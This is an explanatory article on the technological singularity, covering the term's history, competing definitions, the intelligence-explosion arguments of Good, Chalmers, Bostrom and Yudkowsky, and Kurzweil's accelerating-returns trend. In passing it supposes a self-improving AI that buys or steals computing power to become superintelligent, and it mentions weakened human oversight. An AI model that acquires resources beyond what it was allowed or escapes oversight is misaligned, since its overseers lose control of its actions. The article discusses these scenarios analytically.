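# The technological singularity: its definitions, the intelligence-explosion argument and its relation to cyberspace

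## What "singularity" means and where the word comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, especially in machine intelligence, becomes so fast or so deep that people can no longer manage or foresee their affairs as they did before. The idea took its name from mathematics in the 1950s and its popular form from science fiction in the 1980s. Economists have since taken it up, and people who run AI companies discuss it publicly.

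People disagree about whether such a point lies ahead partly because the word covers four claims. The self-improvement claim is that AI systems will help to build better AI systems, which will help even more, leading to runaway progress. The trend claim is that technology as a whole has been speeding up for a very long time and is heading for an abrupt change. The prediction claim is that nobody living before a certain point can foresee what comes after it. The network claim is that connected computers and their users will together form a superhuman intelligence.

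### The mathematical and the physical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is undefined or infinite. The expression 10/(10 − t) has one at t = 10, where the denominator is zero. If t is measured in years, the expression equals 1 at the start, 2 after 5 years, 10 after 9 years and 100 after 9.9 years. This growth is called hyperbolic. The value exceeds any given number before year 10, and its graph rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line, an asymptote, that it never reaches.

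Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 5 years also reaches 2 after 5 years, but it is only about 3.5 after 9 years, 3.9 after 9.9 and 4 after 10, and it keeps growing from there. The two curves differ because the exponential's doubling time stays at 5 years, while the hyperbola's halves with each doubling. The hyperbola first doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and the infinite series of these times adds up to exactly 10 years. An exponential quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate (dx/dt = kx), whereas the hyperbola's percentage rate is proportional to x (dx/dt = x²/10), so it rises from 10% a year when x is 1 to 100% a year when x is 10.

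Acceleration alone does not produce a singularity either. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is finite on every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books did much to popularise the word, thinks the history of technology often follows this pattern. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) therefore expects growth rates that look vertical to ordinary humans but remain strictly finite. When a formula does run to infinity, people usually conclude that it no longer describes the quantity it was meant to model. For example, one year past its singularity, 10/(10 − t) gives −10, which is meaningless as a level of technology.

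In physics, by contrast, a singularity is part of a black hole. A lay account in the magazine The Sun describes it as the spot at the centre where collapsing matter has reached infinite density, and the event horizon as the border around it, inside which gravity is too strong for light to escape. The known laws of physics break down at the centre but still work at the horizon, although an observer outside receives no signal from within. If a technological singularity resembled the centre, it would be a point at which the ordinary regularities of history stopped holding. If it resembled the horizon, people today could not see past it, whatever regularities might hold on the far side.

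### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was the first to use the word in print about human history. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology's accelerating progress and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

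Ulam gives the remark only this one sentence in a string of reminiscences, but later writers have relied on it heavily. He puts other remarks of von Neumann's in quotation marks but not this one, and he does not make clear which speaker came up with the phrase. Kurzweil prints it as von Neumann's own words. It is also unclear how technically anyone meant "essential". In the theory of complex functions, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity, whereas 10/(10 − t) tends to infinity as t approaches 10. The sentence is about acceleration and a break in human affairs, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

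Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught computer science at San Diego State University, connected the term to machine intelligence. He told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that he had first used it in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a passage from it as its earliest example. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the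 world to stay intelligible. His image refers to the centre of a black hole, but the event horizon better fits a future that writers cannot see into.

Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known statement, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The creation of minds greater than human ones would cause it, and he listed four ways such minds might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity, links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took from the statistician I. J. Good the 1965 argument that a machine better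 than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge's essay therefore contains all four claims. He opens with the acceleration of technology, borrows Good's runaway, says that existing models will fail, and counts networks among the possible causes. He regarded superhuman minds as the essential part. He thought von Neumann had still been speaking of normal progress, and that without such minds the result would be merely a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he granted that both versions end in a situation nobody can know in advance, and said they differ in the cause. According to a profile by Elon University, he also said that his was a "very narrow" vision among the apocalyptic ones in circulation: if people can make a machine as smart as a human, it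 is a small step to make one that is smarter.

Other writers had already used the word more broadly. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, another of the dictionary's examples, describes singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Change that fast could happen without any superhuman mind.

Kurzweil's 2005 book belongs to this wider use. He describes the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, exponential trends drive this change, which culminates in people merging with their technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeats that the word is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. He says he chose it because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend so radical a shift.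 But he adds that they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens, so for him the incomprehension is temporary. Vinge, by contrast, told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

### Three schools and a fourth claim

By 2007 the mixture of meanings had begun to irritate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. In a post that year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

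He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. He called Vinge's school Event Horizon. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything better gadgets could bring. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.

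Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process surges to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level in virtually every domain, before it reaches physical limits.

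Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the Event Horizon school's claim that nobody can foresee what such minds will do, and the Intelligence Explosion school's claim that progress will by then have outpaced the old curve. A person who argues for "the singularity" by combining Kurzweil's graphs, Good's loop and Vinge's unknowability is using premises that contradict one another in their strong forms.

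Yudkowsky also expected a definition of the singularity to state a thesis, with premises and a conclusion. He thought an older definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, failed this test. They had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow, and he asked what was supposed to follow from that. His history is less reliable, since he credits Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge's own essay quotes the earlier sentence from Ulam.

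The network claim does not belong to any of the three schools. Vinge treated it as one of several routes to a superhuman mind, though he thought the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might get there first. The claim deserves separate treatment because it places the new intelligence in cyberspace, the world of connected computers, their data and their users, and doesn't require anyone to build a single machine that thinks.

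| Claim | What would have to happen for it to be true | Which other claims it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI systems speed up AI research by more than the growing difficulty of that research slows it down, until progress runs away | None by itself. The prediction claim follows if the process ends in superhuman minds and Vinge is right about them |
| Trend | Broad measures of technology keep rising at such a pace that human life breaks with its past | None. In its strong form it conflicts with the prediction claim |
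| Prediction | Something appears, in Vinge's version a superhuman mind, whose effects nobody can work out beforehand | None. The mind could arrive slowly and by any route |
| Network | Connected computers and their users come to act as one intelligence beyond any human's | The prediction claim, if Vinge is right about superhuman minds. Neither of the others |

An intelligence explosion could be foreseeable, for instance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems took over all of AI research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, provided that research effort keeps yielding progress as it has in the past and no other bottleneck appears. They stress that the data are thin and the model stylised, and the forecast may well be wrong. But it gives a cause, a size and a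 duration, and they also discuss likely consequences such as weaker human oversight. Anyone who accepts this forecast accepts the self-improvement claim but rejects the absolute form of the prediction claim.

Conversely, there could be a break in history without a runaway. If engineers, with no help from AI, built a machine that did every job as well as a person and cost less than a living wage, and nobody ever managed to improve on it, paid work might end, and with it the way most people support themselves. That would be a break with the human past even though machine intelligence had stopped improving. Vinge understood von Neumann's singularity as this general type of break, one that normal progress brings about.

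These claims are logically independent, but they can still be connected in practice. Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, and so when prediction would fail. He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware would stop improving because nobody had been able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. In that scenario, the trend can't continue without self-improvement.

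### Definitions in 2026

The word's meaning is still unsettled. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described the transition as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, so his remark is best read as a version of the trend claim.

Formal definitions also differ, even for the narrower term "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that one occurs "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". This is the mathematical singularity, as in the curve 10/(10 − t). Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also describes rapid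 and accelerating progress. It sorts explosions by what AI has to improve to drive them: software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well. Neither of these last two definitions involves infinity, and Yudkowsky's chain reaction also stopped at physical limits.

A process can satisfy one definition and fail the other. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for eighteen months and then levelled off, it would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. If t in 10/(10 − t) counted decades, the curve would still go to infinity after a century, but capabilities would only double in the first fifty years, and for most of the century nobody would see years of progress squeezed into months.

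Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their test is how strongly the current level of technology affects its rate of improvement. If a 1% higher level makes technology improve more than 1% faster, the growth rate rises. If improvement is exactly 1% faster, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1% faster, the growth rate falls. For 10/(10 − t), improvement is about 2% faster. The strength of this effect can change over time, so an acceleration may be temporary.

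They avoid basing their definitions on "recursive self-improvement", because people have used the term for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, as almost every technology has, to one that has fully automated its own improvement. In the most useful sense, which lies between these, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more, with or without human help. Chan and colleagues' sense of "intelligence explosion" is closer to what most writers since Good have meant, and "singular growth" is a clearer name for a curve that exceeds every finite level before a fixed date.

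## The intelligence-explosion argument

The self-improvement claim goes back to a few lines in I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

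Parts of the idea were older. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Good had written in 1959 that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one. In the later essay, he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles its successors would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

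Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, adds a step that explains why the machine could improve on itself and not merely on human work. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is at most the best machine that people can build. A machine that designs better than people do can build something better than that, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This repetition is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

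For repeated improvement to produce an explosion, each gain in intelligence must lead to a large enough further gain, a premise Good leaves out. Chalmers gives the case of a 10% increase that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, yet none gets more than about 21% above the starting point. If every generation improves by 10% instead, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the start. Good's definition fits both series. The generations must also be short enough. If each of those 49 generations took ten years, the hundredfold rise would take almost five centuries, which few people would call an explosion.

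### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that readers could see each assumption. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, so a machine doesn't need to be conscious to count. The argument then has three premises:

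1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

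Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. An opponent can reply that the brain is more than a mechanism, or that evolution needed enormous luck. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years.

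The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but improving the process of conception doesn't make children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain, although emulations on fast hardware might help to find another route. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, looks extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or prolong the training. Opponents of the premise would have to accept quite a coincidence, either that humans happen to sit at a peak of possible intelligence or that their ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at their own level.

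The third premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system above the human level, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. AI₁ can then create a system that exceeds anything AI₀ could create by the same factor. That system is AI₂, which can create AI₃, and so on. If every step multiplies intelligence by at least δ, the series eventually passes any multiple of human intelligence, including whatever multiple counts as AI++.

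The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. It depends mostly on an assumption behind the third premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% violate it. However, the thesis only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

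The thesis has to hold on a sensible scale of intelligence. Suppose each successive machine scores 10% more than its predecessor on one measure. On a second measure, the logarithm of the first, each machine gains the same number of points, which is an ever smaller percentage, so the thesis fails. Chalmers accepts this and asks only that the measure match ordinary judgements about which systems are far beyond humans. Nobody has a measure that settles the matter, and Ord calls the problem of measuring intelligence "extremely thorny".

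Chalmers therefore also gives a version that doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. It applies to any capacity G, such as programming ability. G(x) is how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) is the most that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can build systems with more of it than they have, and if multiplying G by some factor always multiplies G′ by at least as much. For example, if programming ability is self-amplifying and people can build a system with 1.1 times their own, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on, leading to an explosion in programming ability.

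An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if no other capacities increased with it. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, H, which always increases when G rises enough. The capacity to do science is a plausible example of H. Happiness is a much less plausible one, although a very good designer might still be able to build happy systems. How strongly such capacities are correlated in machines is an empirical question, and the correlations that psychologists find in humans may not hold there.

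In this version of the argument, three kinds of obstacle could prevent an explosion. Under a structural obstacle, no interesting capacity amplifies itself, because humans are near the upper limit, cannot build anything above their own level, or get shrinking gains when they do. Under a correlation obstacle, some capacity grows but brings nothing of interest with it. Under a manifestation obstacle, the capacity to build better systems exists but goes unused. Chalmers counts only manifestation obstacles as defeaters, which he divides into situational defeaters, such as disasters or a shortage of energy, and motivational ones, such as a ban or reluctance.

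Chalmers thinks shrinking gains may be the most serious structural obstacle, but replies only briefly. He says that fairly small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that somewhat more ability can lead to a far better product, but the proportionality thesis requires the product to be a better designer in turn. Turing's computers designed nothing, so the example doesn't support the thesis, which is the premise Chalmers's argument most needs and its weakest.

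He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. People might prevent the research, or AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors is not in their interest. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because it would only make it more likely that another country got there first. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create successors might overcome everyone else's reluctance, but perhaps only if it was the first, since existing AI+ systems could hold back a later one.

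### Returns and resistance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that effort a given gain requires.

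If a fixed team works on a system whose recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence, I, rises by the same amount each year. If the system takes over the work, and its optimisation power is proportional to I, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to I, growth is proportional to I², as in the curve 10/(10 − t). But recalcitrance might instead rise in proportion to I, which would cancel out the system's growing optimisation power, and intelligence would again rise by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rose faster than that, progress would slow down even as the system became more capable.

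Bostrom's ratio does not give the size of either term, and both are hard to estimate from history because effort and results have grown together. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes this point about Moore's law. In many industries, costs have fallen exponentially, but production has also grown exponentially, doubling in less time than costs took to halve. A steady fall in cost may therefore reflect growing effort on a problem that never got easier.

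In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same issue as a question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He compares this process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows only if k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1. In the Chicago pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

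It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as the size of the return. For AI, a cycle is the time from one system to its improved successor. Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence must behave like uranium, and he mentions a difference that would favour growth, which is that an AI might look for ways around an obstacle and uranium cannot.

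He sketches what would happen at different values of k. If returns are logarithmic, improvement soon slows to almost nothing. Using logarithms to base 10, a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 adds less than 0.000003. Millions of AIs as capable as von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. With k slightly above 1, AI systems join the world economy and gradually speed it up. With k far above 1 and short cycles, one system could rewrite its own software, buy or steal more computing power, and become superintelligent without waiting for a new chip factory.

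Yudkowsky thinks this last case likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement had been much harder than the one before. These improvements also came from natural selection, a crude process with no foresight. People later built agriculture, science and industry with brains they could not redesign, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence. Finally, psychologists have documented many errors in human reasoning, which suggests to him that intelligence could rise well above the human level.

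This is indirect evidence from a single lineage. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the same period, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and that could have masked rising difficulty. He also grants that the steps that were hard for evolution may differ from those that are hard for engineers.

Yudkowsky expected that a self-improving system without outside help would either stall or break through quickly, with only a narrow range in between where it would make slow, steady progress. AI research in 2026 does not test this prediction cleanly, because the systems have outside help. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but people still supervise the work.

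### One system or a whole economy

Yudkowsky debated much of this with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, and they later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff. Both expected machine intelligence to change the world radically, but they disagreed about whether one system could race ahead of everyone else or whether growth would come from a whole economy of people and machines.

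Hanson had written models in which software copies of human brains supply skilled labour and the world economy doubles within months. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, so each AI would improve far more through the rest of the world's work than through its own. Yudkowsky adds that Hanson had not confirmed this summary.

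Whether one AI developer could pull far ahead of its rivals depends largely on whether improvements spread faster than the leader can reinvest them. Around 2013 China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their useful genes reached the chimpanzees. Improvements would spread between AI developers, as knowledge does between countries, if improved code worked in rival systems and selling a discovery was more profitable than keeping it. They would not spread if each system was so idiosyncratic, or each company so secretive, that rivals could not use its discoveries. Yudkowsky leaned towards this second possibility, mainly because he expected the returns on reinvestment to be huge. If progress accelerated steeply enough, even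 a seven-day lead could grow until rivals could no longer catch up.

Chan and colleagues cite figures that put the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. A large training run can take three months or more. The lead is therefore little longer than one such run, and the leader cannot get many generations ahead before others catch up. For now this supports Hanson's position. If each generation took only a week, though, a four-month lead would amount to about 17 generations.

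Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, such as the one that followed the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky objected that everyone picks a different precedent. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, while one sceptic classed the singularity with beliefs in a coming new world, which have never yet come true. Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, which people can at least check against the facts one by one. But he conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, which leaves much room for error in his own.

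### More copies, faster thinking, better thinking

An operator can increase machine thinking by running more copies of a system, running each copy faster, or building a system that thinks better. Chalmers treats these separately, stipulating that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. He also describes a "speed explosion" that needs no improvement in quality. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

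Copies and speed are easy to confuse with quality because all three raise output. Ten times as many researchers can try ten times as many ideas, but some will duplicate each other's work, and the extra researchers help little where each result depends on the one before. Faster researchers can get through such a sequence sooner, but they still have to wait for slow experiments. Neither more copies nor more speed guarantees an insight that the original system could not have reached. Yudkowsky remarks that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

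Ord finds that recent mathematical models often blur this distinction. They calculate the total amount of AI labour (L) by multiplying the compute available for research (C) by the efficiency of the AI systems (A). If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. Ord calls the resulting rapid growth in the quantity of labour a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make their systems more intelligent and would presumably do so where that worked better. But such a model cannot show that quality would rise to superintelligence.

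How quickly AI can improve AI also depends on whether it does so through hardware or software. In a hardware loop, AI systems help design better chips or produce more of them. In a software loop, they improve the algorithms, code and training data so that existing chips can do more. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction before it can help with the next round, while developers can use better software almost immediately.

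Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the proceeds could be reinvested at the same rate every hour, the second would grow to more than 6,300 times the original sum in a year. A rational AI would therefore improve its own code before building factories. The calculation assumes that small gains keep coming at the same rate, but Yudkowsky expects code improvements to reach a ceiling eventually.

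For decades, faster chips have run better chip-design software, which has helped engineers design even faster chips, without causing an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the feedback loop in AI software may differ because AI systems would do much more of the work. When people do most of a job, better tools speed up only the remainder. As AI systems take over more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one.

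### An automated research workforce

In its 2026 form, the argument starts with AI systems that are as good as experts at AI research. It no longer requires a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues argue that such systems would enlarge the research workforce, which would build better systems and so enlarge the workforce again. Their group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

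The group estimates how large the workforce would be at the start. AI models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the group takes as one researcher's day of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

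10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about 20 million researchers. A researcher-day might take ten times as many tokens or ten times fewer, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computation as today's systems, although they may need far more per token or far more tokens per task. It also assumes that every token goes to research, whereas OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers. Finally, it assumes that a model's output in a working day is equivalent to an expert's day of work, even though the benchmark models were not experts at the whole job. The conclusion that the workforce would be large is still fairly robust, because even if these assumptions together made the figure a thousand times too high, 20,000 researchers would remain,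 more than the companies employ now.

It is less clear how much faster that workforce would make progress. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse case, in which AI had a tenth of today's researchers and progress would probably slow dramatically. But the comparison is lopsided, because each remaining researcher would then have ten times as much computing power for experiments. If the workforce instead grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of what researchers have now. Twenty million automated researchers would also use much of the available compute for their own thinking.

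The automated workforce would grow, and this growth would turn automation into a feedback loop. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. The same budget would therefore run a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years at the slowest rate, or eight months at the fastest. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same growth.

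Developers can also use better software to train more capable systems instead of running more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains enlarge the effective workforce proportionally, so that a system twice as capable counts as two researchers, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Their argument also requires research labour to grow faster than the difficulty of AI research. These two conditions play the same role as the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument, except that researchers can try to estimate the second one from past data.

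## The singularity as the end point of accelerating trends

Some people who predict a singularity find that technological progress has been accelerating and extend that trend into this century. Their argument doesn't depend on a machine that designs its own successor. Kurzweil has made it in more detail than most, including predicted dates.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that both speed up because each stage uses the methods the previous one produced. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, and the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions. By the year 1000, a comparable change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He adds that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective,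 so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.

Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for a technique such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. He thinks each paradigm delivers exponential growth until engineers exhaust it and switch to another. For computing, his main example, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and sorted them into five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, which Kurzweil expected to end by 2019 and be replaced by a sixth.

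He also claims that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. This figure comes from counting each whole decade at the pace reached at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, as there is for calculations per second per dollar.

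The law has become associated with two dates, 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created, which he calls the singularity. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps both dates but changes the expected route. In 2005 he thought engineers would reach human-level AI largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods, while the later book relies much more on neural networks and large language models.

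In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent in about 2037, and he expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049. A simulation detailed enough to copy every neuron's behaviour might need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by only ten years. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to a slowdown in computing progress than to an error about the brain's capacity.

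In the appendix, he also explains why he expects double exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. He thinks the data so far fit a double exponential, and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

### Milestones chosen after the fact

Much of the historical evidence for the law is a list of milestones chosen by whoever compiles it. Kurzweil plots such events on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis shows the time since each event, and the vertical axis shows the gap to the next one. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and he interprets this as steady acceleration.

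A list of events chosen only by date can produce the same line. If someone picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from 1 billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to 10 years ago, the gap between each event and the next is always 90% of the time since the earlier one, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. Any list that thins out towards the distant past will look roughly like this, and most lists do, because people know and care more about recent events. The line also converges on the time when its author lives. A scholar who drew the graph in 1500 could have found that history was accelerating towards a climax in 1500.

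Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. They showed the same acceleration. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his thesis, but a weaker one to the charge of bias towards the present, because the lists' modern compilers had the same reasons as Kurzweil to crowd events towards their own time.

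Kurzweil's computing series is better evidence, since it tracks a measurable quantity against calendar time, but how long the trend can last is disputed. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes literally the claim that technological progress would double within fourteen years of 2000, again within the next seven, and so on. If every doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many of them would fit into 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, and technology would become infinite in 2028, which Bess considers absurd. Kurzweil would have to agree, since his own model contains no such date, but then the doubling times can't keep halving.

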